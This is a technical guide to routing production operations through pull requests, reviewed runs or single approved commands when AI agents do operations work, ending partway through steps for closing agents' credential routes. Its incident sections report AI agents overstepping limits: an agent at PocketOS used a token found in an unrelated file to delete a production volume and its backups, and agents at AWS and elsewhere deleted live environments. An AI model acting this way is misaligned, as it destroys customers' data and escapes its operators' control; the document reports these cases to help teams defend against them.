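# Production operations that cannot be reviewed as commits, and how they are routed for AI agents

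## How a pull-request-only rule limits an agent

Production is the live copy of a software system, the one that customers use and that holds their data. AI agents are programs in which a language model reads files, runs tools and carries out tasks over many steps, and they can now do much of the work of changing production. A wrong command from an agent does the same damage as one from an engineer. Many teams therefore let an agent change production only by writing the change into a file, which someone else reviews and a separate program applies. This rule is called the pull-request boundary.

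A pull-request-only rule suits many changes, such as new settings, new software versions or extra servers, but works poorly for altering a database's structure, deleting customer records, clearing a cache or running a command during an outage. A team that adopts the rule still has to get this work done and decide what part an agent may take in it. To decide well, the team needs to understand what the rule does in the cases where it works.

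### Commits, pull requests and controllers

Teams keep a system's files in a repository, which stores their full history, usually using the version-control program Git. A commit is one recorded change to those files. Git gives each commit a unique ID that identifies the specific changes, when they were made and who made them, according to GitHub's *Commits*. A repository can hold several parallel lines of work, called branches. The team treats one branch, often named "main", as the official version.

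A pull request is a proposal to merge the commits on one branch into another. GitHub's *About pull requests* lists what reviewers can see on a pull request's page: the conversation, the commits, the results of automated checks, and the diff, which shows line by line what the merge would add and remove. Reviewers can comment on individual lines of the diff. A merge box shows what is still blocking the merge, such as a missing approval.

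Merging a pull request changes only the files in a repository. Production changes only when a program acts on those files, and in the setups covered here that program is a controller. Kubernetes is a widely used system for running software across a cluster of machines. *Controllers*, part of its documentation, compares a controller to a thermostat. A person sets the temperature they want (the desired state), and the thermostat measures the room (the current state) and switches the heating on or off to bring the two closer. A controller repeatedly does the same for software. Engineers call this process reconciliation, and they call a gap between the files and the running system drift.

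The thermostat works because the person gives it a temperature. "Twenty degrees" is declarative, meaning that it describes an end result, so a machine can check it every minute without harm. An imperative instruction, such as "Run the heating for ten minutes", is a command, and a machine that repeated it every minute would never turn the heating off.

Kubernetes supports an imperative style, a declarative style, and one in between. In the imperative style, an engineer types a command such as `kubectl scale deployment web --replicas=5`, which acts on the live system at once. The Kubernetes documentation recommends such commands for beginners and one-off tasks, but notes that they do not fit into change review, leave no audit trail, and leave no record except the live state. In the middle style, the engineer points the command at a file that can be kept in Git and reviewed, but the change is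 still not declarative because the engineer names the operation, such as "create" or "replace". In the fully declarative style, the engineer supplies a directory of files, and the tool works out what to create, update or delete.

### The four principles of GitOps

GitOps is the practice of running a system from a Git repository that holds its desired state. Garfield and Rigby (2021), in *OpenGitOps 1.0 is finally here and why you should care*, credit the term to Alexis Richardson and describe how a working group of companies, among them Amazon, GitHub and Red Hat, settled what it means. OpenGitOps, the project that came out of that work, sets four principles:

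1. Declarative: the desired state describes an end result.
2. Versioned and immutable: the store never overwrites an old version of the desired state, and it keeps the complete history.
3. Pulled automatically: software agents fetch the desired state from the store themselves.
4. Continuously reconciled: software agents keep observing the actual state and try to apply the desired state.

The "software agents" in this wording are controllers, such as the programs Argo CD and Flux. They have nothing to do with AI agents.

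The second principle requires more than using Git. Garfield and Rigby give the example of a file that specifies the program version tagged "latest". The file stays the same while the program behind the tag changes, so the history no longer shows which version ran, and nobody can roll back to that version.

The third principle separates GitOps from older pipelines, in which a trigger such as a merge starts a job that pushes the change to production. Many teams still use push jobs. GitHub's *Applying GitOps principles to your operations* (2023) notes that many platforms have no controller to pull changes, and it accepts a push job as a fallback with two known defects: updates arrive more slowly, and drift can build up because nothing checks for it between runs. Push jobs have another drawback when AI agents are involved. They need a production credential that the repository's own automation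 can reach, which puts it much closer to the agent than a credential inside a controller would be.

OpenGitOps' *GitOps Glossary v1.0.0* defines "continuous" in the fourth principle to mean that reconciliation keeps happening, not that it happens instantly, so a merged change can take a while to reach production.

### One change from edit to production

Suppose a shop's web service runs as three identical copies, or replicas, on a Kubernetes cluster, and traffic is rising. An engineer asks an agent to raise the number to five. The repository contains a file that describes the service, and the agent edits one line of it on a new branch:

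```diff
 spec:
-  replicas: 3
+  replicas: 5
```

The agent commits the edit and opens a pull request that explains the reason. Automated checks look for errors in the file and may do a dry run, which lists the effects of a change without making it. A reviewer sees in the diff that the number of copies changes from 3 to 5. She considers whether the cluster has room for two more copies and whether the database behind the service can take the extra connections. She approves the change, and she or a colleague merges it. Production still runs three copies after the merge, although the official file now specifies five.

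Argo CD continuously compares the live state with the files in Git, as its *Overview* describes, and marks an application as "OutOfSync" when the two differ. Depending on how the team has configured it, Argo CD then either updates the live system to match the files automatically or waits for a person to start the sync. The sync writes the new number into the service's record inside the cluster. Controllers built into Kubernetes find three running copies where the record now requires five, and start two more.

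Each step uses a different credential:

| Step | Who acts | Credential | What it opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit, commit, open the pull request | AI agent | Write access to one branch | The proposed files |
| Approve | Reviewer | Repository account with the right to approve | The pull request |
| Merge | Reviewer or colleague | Repository account with the right to merge | The main branch |
| Compare and sync | Argo CD | Read access to the repository, plus a cluster credential | The production cluster |
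| Start two copies | Kubernetes' built-in controllers | The cluster's internal accounts | The production cluster |

The agent's credential can be very narrow. Copilot cloud agent, a coding agent hosted by GitHub, can push to only one branch and cannot run other Git commands. It also cannot mark its own pull request as ready for review, approve it or merge it, so a person has to do all three. By default, the repository's automated workflows, some of which have access to secrets, do not run on the agent's changes until a person approves the run.

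Argo CD stores its repository and cluster credentials as Kubernetes secrets. Its interface never returns them to a caller, and it redacts them from its logs. The agent can write a change but needs Argo CD, which cannot write changes itself, to apply it to production.

### What the rule gives

Under a pull-request-only rule, a person sees an agent's change before it takes effect, but only if the repository enforces review. GitHub lets a team block any merge that lacks a set number of approvals, assign reviewers automatically based on which files changed, and turn off the option to bypass these checks. Without such settings, review is optional, and people skip it when they are busy.

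In a pull request, the reviewer approves the same lines that the controller later applies. In a chat window, by contrast, an engineer might agree to "scale the web service up a bit" and the agent would compose the command afterwards. The approved lines do not always determine what is deployed, however. The "latest" tag can point to a different image after the review. Kubernetes files can also refer to further repositories, and Argo CD's maintainers caution that anyone with write access to a trusted repository can use this to bring in resources that operators cannot easily search or audit. Reading a line also does not always reveal its effect. A harmless-looking edit to a cloud database's settings can force the tool to destroy the database and build a new one, which is why GitHub recommends a dry run before the merge.

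The team gets a history with almost no extra work, because each commit records who changed what and when, and the pull request usually adds the reason and the discussion. If five copies turn out to overload the database, the team can restore the earlier file, and the controller will go back to running three.

Finally, the agent needs no production credential. If it can write only to the branch, an agent that misunderstands its task or obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page can do little more than open a bad pull request. This is probably the most valuable part of the arrangement for AI agents because, unlike the other benefits, it doesn't depend on a reviewer paying attention.

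### How far agents already work this way

Agents already propose infrastructure changes in large numbers. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) examined 349,156 pull requests made to public GitHub repositories between January 2025 and May 2026. Each changed files that describe cloud resources or server settings for tools such as Terraform and Ansible. Agents openly submitted 3.1 percent of them, and another 8.0 percent came from developers' or bots' accounts but contained commits with traces of an agent. The monthly number of agent pull requests rose from fewer than 100 before May 2025 to 8,057 in May 2026, more than a fifth of that month's total.

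These figures are lower bounds, since an agent that leaves no trace counts as a human. They also don't cover private repositories, where companies presumably keep most of their production configuration, or Kubernetes files like the one in the example. A merge in a public repository does not prove that any controller applied the result.

How well the rule limits an agent depends partly on the length of its pull requests and whose account it uses. The median agent pull request is 302 lines when submitted under someone else's account and 247 when openly labelled, compared with 71 for humans, so a reviewer has far more to read than one changed number. Barrak and colleagues also tentatively flag 27.9 percent of the agent pull requests that remove infrastructure as possibly destroying a resource that holds data. Agents that work under someone else's name outnumber the openly labelled ones by 2.6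 to 1, and an agent that uses a developer's account may well have all of that developer's rights in the repository, including the right to merge.

Pull requests are not always reviewed. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, studied 26,999 merged pull requests from June and July 2025, all in projects with more than 100 GitHub stars. Among agent pull requests that changed application code and deployment files together, 43.1 percent in one dataset and 56.2 percent in the other merged without any comment or review from anyone other than the author, typically within about half an hour. Of comparable human pull requests, 19.0 percent merged without such feedback.

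The higher agent figure is based on only 80 pull requests and the human one on 79, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The measure also cannot detect a developer who read the agent's diff carefully and merged it without comment. Still, a great many of these pull requests show no sign of the second person that the pull-request rule is supposed to guarantee.

### The two assumptions

The rule assumes, first, that the change can be written as a lasting desired state. "Five replicas" is one, because a controller can keep checking the number of replicas and restore it if it changes. "Clear the cache" is a one-time action. Once the cache is cleared, there is no lasting state to compare against, and a controller that tried to enforce the instruction would clear the cache repeatedly.

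The OpenGitOps glossary defines desired state as all the configuration data needed to recreate a system so that the copies behave identically, and adds that this generally excludes persistent application data such as the contents of a database. GitOps therefore does not aim to manage customer records, which are often the part of production that is hardest to replace. Restoring an old commit brings back a deleted line of configuration but not a deleted customer record. Schema migrations, one-off scripts and emergency commands also fit the GitOps model poorly, for different reasons.

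The second assumption is that the repository is the agent's only route to production. Branch protection only controls changes to a branch, so it doesn't stop an agent from using a database password in a settings file or a cloud login that is still active on the laptop where the agent runs. The repository itself can also provide a way around review. GitHub warns that if a team lets workflows run without approval, unreviewed code from Copilot may gain access to the repository's secrets.

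A pull-request-only rule assumes that every production change can be made through a commit and that the agent has no other route to production. These assumptions tend to fail together. When a team wants an agent to correct some rows in a database, no commit will do it, and the quickest fix is to give the agent a database login. The agent then has direct access to production data that no controller can restore.

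## Sorting operations by what a commit can carry

A team can find out how much of its work could go through pull requests by listing what people did in production over the last few months. Memory is unreliable, so it helps to check command histories, database logs and incident notes too. In Google's podcast episode *Imperative vs. Declarative Change Workflows with Dominic Hutton & Niccolo' Cascarano*, Cascarano estimates that a lucky team finds half of its system described in files, with the rest in documents or people's heads.

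The team then asks five questions about each operation on the list.

### Does it leave a lasting state that a file can describe?

A commit can carry the request "resize the disk", even though it is worded as a command, because its result is a size that a file can record and a controller can check. The company Helix enlarged a nearly full disk on its cluster this way. Flux applied the change from Git, and the storage software expanded the disk while the service kept running, reducing disk usage from 91.5 percent to 37 percent. "Restart the service" leaves no such result to record, because the service runs the same version with the same settings afterward.

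Teams also misjudge which operations will happen only once. *Prodspec and Annealing* (Palatin and Beyer, 2021) describes how Google uses Prodspec to hold the intended state of a service and Annealing to keep changing production to match it. Engineers there sometimes had to repeat the "one-time setup" of a cluster, for instance when someone later wanted a test copy, so Google encourages teams to declare such setups as well.

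### Does its effect depend on live data that the reviewer cannot see?

Suppose an agent proposes this statement to clear out abandoned accounts:

```sql
DELETE FROM accounts WHERE last_login < '2025-01-01';
```

A reviewer can check the delete statement's syntax and date, but can't tell from the diff whether its condition matches 400 accounts or 4 million. If a bug stopped the service from recording logins last year, the statement will delete active customers, and the diff won't show it. The matching rows can also change between the approval and the run, so teams count them again just before deleting.

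Sometimes a program can check the live system for the reviewer. Annealing runs a set of checks before each change, and one of them blocks any change that would cut a service's capacity below its highest recent usage. With a check like that, lowering a replica count is reasonably safe as a commit even if the reviewer doesn't know today's traffic. A general check for whether a statement selects the right customers is much harder to write.

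### Must it run exactly once, or in a fixed order?

Controllers repeat their work by design, which can make a one-off operation run again. A Kubernetes Job runs a program until it finishes. Kubernetes' *Automatic Cleanup for Finished Jobs* describes a setting that deletes a finished Job after a chosen time. In *Lifecycle of kubernetes_job with ttl_seconds_after_finished = 0*, a post on HashiCorp's forum, a user had set that time to zero for a Job that configured a new database. The user found that Terraform created and ran the Job again every time, probably because it found no Job in the cluster.

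The harm from a repeated run depends on whether the operation is idempotent, meaning that running it many times has the same effect as running it once. "Set every empty country field to 'unknown'" is idempotent, but a second run of "Add ten euros to each balance" pays every customer again. SUSE's *Kubernetes Jobs Deployment Strategies in Continuous Delivery Scenarios* advises making Jobs idempotent because a delivery tool may recreate them.

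Order causes a different problem because annealing always works from the newest snapshot of the intended state, so it may never apply a state that existed only between two commits. Suppose one commit adds a new column, a script copies the old column's data into it, and a second commit removes the old column. If someone merges both commits within a minute, the controller may apply them together, removing the old column before the script can copy its data. Palatin and Beyer's remedy is to wait until the intermediate state is live before changing the files again.

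### Does reverting the commit undo it?

Some changes do not always revert cleanly. Pulumi's *GitOps Best Practices I Wish I Had Known Before* lists schema migrations, changes to storage volumes and rotated secrets among them. Red Hat's claim, in an article in favour of GitOps, that "a single git revert restores the last known-good state" is true of a replica count but not of Helix's disk. Although the disk's size is a lasting state, Kubernetes can enlarge a volume but not shrink it, so it would reject a revert to the old size.

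If a commit drops a column from a database, reverting the commit restores the column's line in the schema file. The tool that applies the schema may then create the column again, but it will be empty.

A revert can also destroy data. Tamir (2024) points out in *The Hard Truth about GitOps and Database Rollbacks* that undoing the addition of a column deletes everything users have written to it since. Bytebase's *Limitations* warns that its state-based workflow automatically drops a table when someone removes it from the schema file, so reverting the commit that added a table would delete the table and its contents.

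At Google, engineers generally have to mark a resource explicitly for removal, and leaving it out of the configuration is not enough. Palatin and Beyer explain that configuration systems most often fail by returning only part of their content. If Annealing deleted every resource whose entry was missing, a partial read could delete a team's database.

### Can it wait for a review?

The wait includes the review, the automated checks and the time until the controller next compares the files with production. The repository's hosting service also has to be working. Pulumi gives the example of Intuit, a software company that runs 20,000 applications on 200 clusters with Argo CD. Intuit decided it couldn't rely on GitOps to evacuate a failing region, because GitHub's service guarantee allowed for 20 minutes. It wrote a scheduled job that bypasses Git and issues the commands directly.

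A team can often review an urgent operation before anyone needs it. Cascarano recommends preparing emergency operations in advance, because an engineer who writes a script during an outage can easily mistype something and change systems that were working.

### The three routes

The answers lead to one of three routes. A team should try them in the order below and take the first that fits.

An ordinary commit suits an operation that leaves a lasting state, can wait, and has an effect that a reviewer or an automatic check can judge. Using a commit keeps the benefits of the pull-request boundary, most importantly that the agent needs no production credential.

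When a team can write out an operation in full beforehand but a controller should not keep repeating it, a reviewed file that triggers a run is a good fit. In an example from the Flux documentation, one file defines a Job that migrates a database. Flux runs the Job when a release changes the program version named in the file, and it holds back the new application until the Job succeeds. A second Job can refresh the cache afterwards. Terraform actions and Crossplane Operations also support this kind of run. The reviewer can read the exact script, and the agent still needs no credential. The main weakness is that the data may change between the review and the run.

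Approving commands one at a time suits operations that cannot wait or whose correct target depends on the state of production at that moment. The approver sees the exact command next to the current state of its target, and the approval covers only that command.

This third route needs a production credential, which the agent should not hold. Helix warns that an agent that can modify resources with `kubectl`, the Kubernetes command-line tool, can also delete them, because both actions use the same credential. Kubernetes can grant the two rights separately, but an engineer's everyday login usually includes both. A command gateway avoids this problem by holding the credential itself and running only approved commands.

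Single approvals also take up people's attention. Google allows manual approval for especially critical changes, such as deleting data, but keeps it rare so that approvers do not become desensitised. An approver who gets fifty commands a day from the same team will probably approve them quickly.

Whether a revert works matters more for choosing precautions than for choosing a route. An operation that nobody can undo needs a tested backup, and perhaps a second approver, whichever route it takes.

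### Ten common operations

In the table, a pod is a running copy of a program in Kubernetes. A queue holds messages until a program processes them, and draining it here means emptying it by hand. A lock stops two processes from changing the same thing at once, and it becomes stale when the process that took it dies without releasing it. Terraform's state file links its configuration to real cloud resources, and engineers have to repair the file when the links are wrong.

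The answers are judgements for a typical web service, and a team should change them where its own system differs. "Reviewed run" means a reviewed file that triggers a run, and "single command" means a command approved on its own.

| Operation | Lasting state? | Depends on live data? | Once or in order? | Revert undoes it? | Can wait? | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replica change | Yes | Slightly (load) | No | Yes | Usually | Commit |
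| Schema migration | Yes (structure) | Yes (existing rows) | In order | Not if data is lost | Yes | Reviewed run |
| Backfill | No | Yes | Often both | No | Yes | Reviewed run |
| Bulk deletion | No | Yes | Once | No | Usually | Single command |
| Cache purge | No | Slightly (load) | After a release, in order | No | Not in an outage | Reviewed run with a release, otherwise single command |
| Pod restart | No | Yes (health of other pods) | No | Nothing to undo | Rarely | Single command |
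| Secret rotation | Partly | Yes (who uses the old secret) | In order | Not after revocation | Not after a leak | Reviewed run, or single command after a leak |
| Queue drain | No | Yes (waiting messages) | Once | No | Rarely | Single command |
| Stale lock removal | No | Yes (whether the holder is dead) | Once | No | Rarely | Single command |
| Terraform state repair | Partly | Yes (real resources) | In order | Not reliably | Usually | Commit for planned moves and imports, otherwise single command |

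Backfills and bulk deletions both write to many rows, but they take different routes. An engineer can usually write a backfill to skip rows it has already corrected, and can test the script on a copy of the data. A deletion with the wrong condition leaves no rows to correct, so someone should look at the matching rows immediately before it runs. If the team regularly deletes the same kind of data, it may be able to set a lasting rule, such as "keep logs for 30 days", and review that as an ordinary commit.

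An operation that seems to need two routes is often two separate operations. For example, Bytebase advises users of its state-based workflow to keep the database structure in schema files and to put statements that insert, update or delete rows in separate migration files.

But two routes should not control the same setting. Palatin and Beyer report that sharing one part of production between two automation systems caused many synchronisation problems at Google. For example, if an autoscaler adjusts the number of replicas to match traffic, Argo CD may keep changing it back to the number in Git. Pulumi recommends configuring Argo CD to ignore the replica count field.

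### How far the declarative model extends

Some practitioners would shift most entries in the table's last column towards "commit". Munford (2022) considered writing scripts to push commands to his clusters, but concluded that he should not push commands or scripts at all because they would always need human action in every cluster. Pulumi advises engineers who write a script of `kubectl` commands to ask whether a declarative file could replace it, and says it could "nine times out of ten".

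Teams usually extend the model with better controllers, so an operation that seems to need a command may only lack a controller so far. In Red Hat's *Technically Speaking*, Stefan Prodan of the Flux project explains that a team can define a new object type for something outside Kubernetes, such as a database or a storage bucket, and run a specialised controller for it. Tamir similarly proposes a schema controller that compares the desired schema with the live database and works out the migration, whether forwards or backwards.

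Pulumi and the company behind Tamir's controller sell tools of this kind, and "nine times out of ten" is a rule of thumb that isn't based on a count. Google's experience is better evidence. Its systems apply hundreds of declared changes per second, including new database schemas, and Palatin and Beyer say the share of production managed this way tends to grow as engineers get used to it.

They also say Google does not aim to convert everything. A team could declare that a batch job "must have run at least once in the last 24h" and let a controller start it when that stops being true, but they find this awkward. They prefer a step-by-step workflow when engineers care about the exact steps, or when a change includes oddities such as a one-time batch job or user input. Schmidt, who works on Terraform at HashiCorp, likewise says operations such as restarting a service and invalidating a cache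 do not fit Terraform's model of resources.

37signals' *Leaning imperative* favors imperative tools even for setting up servers, partly because a failed command shows exactly where the problem is. This argument concerns lasting configuration, so it has little bearing on cache purges or deletions.

A more serious objection is that putting one-off operations into Git can produce a record without a real review. Kubernetes replaces a service's pods when their template changes, so an engineer can force a restart by committing a new timestamp to an otherwise unused field. The repository then shows an author, a date and an approval, but the reviewer saw only a changed timestamp and couldn't tell from it whether the remaining pods could carry the traffic. The record is also incomplete because, as meekrosoft notes in *Git and the benefits and challenges of everything-as-code*, Git stores the requested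 change but not when it took effect.

ConfigHub (2025), a vendor, offers a compromise it calls "bidirectional GitOps", in which operators can also make changes directly while the product keeps versions and an audit trail. This may improve the record of changes, but someone still has to judge the command before it runs.

AI agents give teams another reason to extend the declarative model, because each operation moved into a file removes one reason to give an agent access to production. But this is only worthwhile if review can still catch mistakes. A team can test this by asking what errors a reviewer could find in the diff. They might find a wrong condition or a missing limit in a backfill script, but little beyond a wrong service name in a commit that changes a timestamp to trigger a restart. The team would do better to approve the restart as a single command, with the health of the other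 pods visible to the approver.

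## Finding and closing direct routes to databases and cloud accounts

Assigning operations to the right route only helps if the agent has to use that route. Branch protection can't ensure this, since a database accepts any valid login. A team with strict review can still lose its data if an agent finds a working credential in a forgotten file.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an agent found such a credential at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs reservations, payments and customer records for car rental businesses. PocketOS kept its production database with Railway, a cloud hosting company. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the PocketOS founder's account, and Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's.

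The agent ran in the code editor Cursor on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of a system that a team uses for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, the disk on which a service keeps its data. To do so it needed an API token, which works like a password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane says PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway one request:

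```graphql
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

Railway's API immediately deleted the volume, which held production data, without requiring confirmation. Crane says the whole event took nine seconds. The deletion also removed the volume's backups, because Railway stored them on the same volume. The newest copy Crane could restore himself was three months old.

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April. Crane wrote in his post on Saturday that it had happened the previous afternoon, and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page gives the same date. Accounts that give 25 April probably use the date of his post.

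On Saturday morning, the rental businesses had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane loaded the old backup and spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports a 30-hour outage. But in Crane's post, 30 hours is the time he had waited for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data. By then the businesses were operating again, with three months of records missing.

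Railway recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's announcement of 27 April and describes the restoration as apparently complete. Abdelwahab also writes that the customer has all its data back. He says Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" for all customers but doesn't specify which copy it used here.

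PocketOS could not have relied on this. On 13 April, another customer had deleted the wrong production volume with the same API call, apparently by hand, and asked for help in antjanlaban's *Postgress volume lost* (2026). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

The two companies disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with narrower access. Crane claims that Railway's tokens had no scopes, so each one could do anything. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed and that this one had account-wide access, the broadest kind. He concedes that Railway's token page did not make the choice obvious. Railway's *Public API* describes tokens limited to one workspace, or to one environment within a project.

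Both have a point, because Railway lets a customer limit where a token works but not what it can do there. The accepted answer in a later forum thread, dimau's *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, confirms that Railway has no read-only tokens. A token limited to the staging environment should have prevented this deletion, but work on live domains may well have needed a production token, which might not have prevented it.

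Written instructions did not stop the agent either. When Crane asked it afterwards why it had deleted the volume, it quoted a rule against running destructive Git commands unless the user requests them. The model composed this explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, though Crane calls it a confession. He concludes, more soundly, that system prompts are advisory and that enforcement has to be built into the API and the token system. The forum answer to dimau recommends custom instructions that tell the agent to ask before destructive operations, the kind of safeguard that had failed at PocketOS.

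Railway has since made volumes deleted through its API recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted through the dashboard already were, according to its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). Abdelwahab says Railway also delays deleting the backups.

The delay does not cover deletions made inside the database. In docrocket-mad's *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer lost a production schema to a single SQL statement. According to the forum's answer, Railway could not undo it because the volume was intact and the customer had no backups. An agent with a database password could still run the same statement.

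### The Kiro outage at Amazon

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in mid-December 2025. According to four people familiar with the matter, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which is normally required.

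Amazon publicly blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer inquired about it. Amazon had also told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that this engineer had broader permissions than expected. The newspaper's sources described a second outage involving another AI tool, but Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

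The dispute is mostly about blame. Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved but calls this a coincidence. In both accounts, the operator had too much access. Amazon argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, and the customer's deletion of the wrong Railway volume on 13 April seems to be an example of that.

Excess access may still be more dangerous when an agent has it than when a person does. Abdelwahab argues that agents take more steps than people do, work from an interpretation of the task that can drift, and tend to keep going after a mistake. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures. Amazon's remedy, mandatory peer review for production access, makes sense whether or not AI tools make mistakes more common.

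*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes another case in which a developer's own access was enough for an agent to delete live systems. Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Because of a setup mistake on his new laptop, the automation treated the live site as duplicates to clean up and erased the network, the services and a database with years of course data. AWS support helped him restore the data. Grigorev later wrote that he had removed his own safety checks by letting the agent both make and execute the changes.

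### What direct interfaces offer an agent

An early experiment suggests why teams give agents direct access. In *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*, Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) built four agents at the University of Michigan to manage virtual machines on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. One wrote Python programs with Azure's software development kit (SDK), one wrote shell commands, one wrote Terraform files, and one clicked through the web portal. The table gives each agent's success rate and average number of steps.

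| Interface | Creating machines | Updating machines | Looking up their state |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDK | 67%, 4.5 steps | 67%, 2 steps | 80%, 1.25 steps |
| Command line | 100%, 1.6 steps | 67%, 3 steps | 80%, 1 step |
| Terraform files | 100%, 2 steps | 33%, 5 steps | 40%, 2.5 steps |
| Web portal | 33%, 46 steps | 67%, 20 steps | 100%, 2.75 steps |

The file-based agent matched the command-line agent at creating machines but did worst at updating them and looking up their state. Its record of existing resources was too long for the model to process at once. Terraform files also describe which machines should exist and contain little about how they are running. A team that wants an agent to diagnose a slow server will therefore probably give the agent access to a command line or an API. The login that lets the agent look up the server often lets it delete the server too.

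Each agent had only one interface, so the study did not show which interface agents prefer. It included only three to five tasks in each category and used models from the GPT-4 generation. Yang and colleagues expected the file-based agent to improve with longer contexts, so the success rates are a poor guide to how current agents perform.

The file-based agent did best on one task, changing a machine from Azure's standard type to its cheaper "spot" type, which means destroying the machine and creating another. It did best because it only had to edit one attribute and Terraform handled the rest. The other three agents failed when they tried to save an image of the old machine. An update that destroys something may therefore be a good candidate for a reviewed file.

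Yang and colleagues proposed that future agents should combine interfaces, and warned that this could cause drift or conflicting updates. Hosting companies have since made direct access easier. Abdelwahab reports that agents increasingly use Railway's command-line tool, and several companies now offer Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which give agents tools for tasks such as running SQL. Barrak and colleagues counted pull requests and found that agents have also taken up infrastructure files in large numbers, so direct access and access through files have grown at the same time.

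### Listing the routes

Before closing any routes, the team lists every credential that the agent, or any program it starts, could use, and records what each one can do. A credential's original purpose is a poor guide to this, as the domain token at PocketOS shows. The search should cover six places.

The configuration files for the agent and the editor it runs in list the MCP servers the agent can call. The team notes which account each server uses, which projects it can reach and whether it has write access.

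Command-line tools such as `aws`, `gcloud` and `kubectl` usually save a login on disk, and any program running under the same user account can use it. An agent that controls a browser can also use a cloud console where a person has already signed in.

*Tokens in files and environment variables.* The team should scan every file on disk that the agent can read, including old scripts, shell histories and `.env` files, which programs use to store passwords and settings. Searching only the current repository is not enough, because the PocketOS agent found its token in a file unrelated to its task.

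An agent started from a developer's terminal normally runs as that developer, so it can use their SSH keys (files used to log in to remote servers), their database client's saved passwords and any administrator role they hold. The Kiro outage involved access inherited this way.

Continuous integration (CI), the automation that tests and deploys code when someone changes the repository, often holds deployment credentials. The team notes which of these credentials a workflow could use without a person approving the run.

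Some agents start sub-agents to handle parts of a task. A sub-agent may inherit the first agent's files and environment variables but have a different list of permitted tools, so a restriction on the first agent's tools may not apply to it.

Documentation helps establish what a credential can reach. Railway, for example, warns that a workspace token can reach every project in the workspace and tells customers to treat it as administrator access.

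### What database and cloud MCP servers leave open

MCP servers need a closer look because many have a "read-only" setting, which doesn't always mean the same thing. Supabase and Neon, which host PostgreSQL databases, both advise against using their MCP servers with production. Supabase tells users never to connect its server to production data, and Neon says its server is intended for local development and code editors.

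Supabase's read-only mode runs queries as a database user that can only read, according to a review by Glama, so the database itself rejects a `DELETE`. Supabase recommends using this mode and limiting the server to one project, but both are optional settings in the server's URL. Without the project limit, the server can reach every project in the account. An agent that can edit its own configuration file might be able to remove these settings.

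In early 2026, Neon's read-only mode restricted which tools an agent could call but not the SQL it could send, according to Neon, so the agent could still insert, update and delete rows through the general `run_sql` tool. The agent could also call `get_connection_string`. A connection string usually contains a database login, which the agent could then use without going through the MCP server. Neon now lets users choose a database role for SQL when they authorise the server, which closes the gap if that role can only read. The authorisation page also has an "Allow writes" box that users have to untick.

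According to Abdelwahab, users of Railway's MCP server sign in through a browser and choose which workspaces and projects it can reach. The server uses short-lived tokens, so users don't have to keep a long-lived token on disk. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong target, so Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

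| Server | Reach unless the user narrows it | Available limits | What can remain open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supabase | All projects, with writes | One project, read-only database user, selected tool groups | Customer data is still readable, and the limits sit in an editable address |
| Neon | All projects the login can reach, with writes | One project, database role, selected tools | SQL writes, if the chosen role allows them |
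| Railway | The workspaces and projects chosen at sign-in | A narrower choice of projects | Changes to anything in the chosen projects that the tools and the login permit |

Amazon and Google also provide MCP servers for their clouds. These servers call the ordinary cloud API with the credential they receive, so what an agent can do through them depends largely on the permissions of the account behind that credential. The team should set those permissions in the cloud account, where they also apply when the agent uses another tool.

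Restrictions in an MCP server apply only to requests that pass through it. The PocketOS agent sent its request straight to Railway's API, so a carefully restricted MCP server would have made no difference while the token was still on disk.

Vendors' tutorials can also lead users to bypass pull requests. A guide from Neon shows an agent testing a schema migration that adds a column on a temporary copy of the database, then asking whether to apply it to production. The user types "yes do it", and the agent applies it. Testing on a copy is good practice, but the change reaches production without a commit or a second reviewer.

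### Closing the routes

A team can close the routes in six steps. The order matters because the later steps require the agent to have its own identity. The times below are rough estimates for a small team, as nobody seems to have measured them.

**1. The agent gets its own account and keys in each system it uses.** The team can then restrict the agent without restricting its developers, and the logs show whether the agent or a developer acted. Neon similarly advises giving each person who uses its MCP server their own key with the minimum permissions. On Railway, the team could create a member account for the agent and give it a project role. A Viewer has read-only access and cannot see environment variables, while an Editor can deploy but cannot delete services or projects.

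Setting up the accounts probably takes a day or two, and someone has to maintain them. The agent's daily work hardly slows down.

**2. Make that identity read-only by default.** In PostgreSQL, a database administrator can create a role for the agent and grant it only the right to read particular tables:

```sql
CREATE ROLE agent_reader LOGIN;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA public TO agent_reader;
GRANT SELECT ON orders, bookings TO agent_reader;
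```

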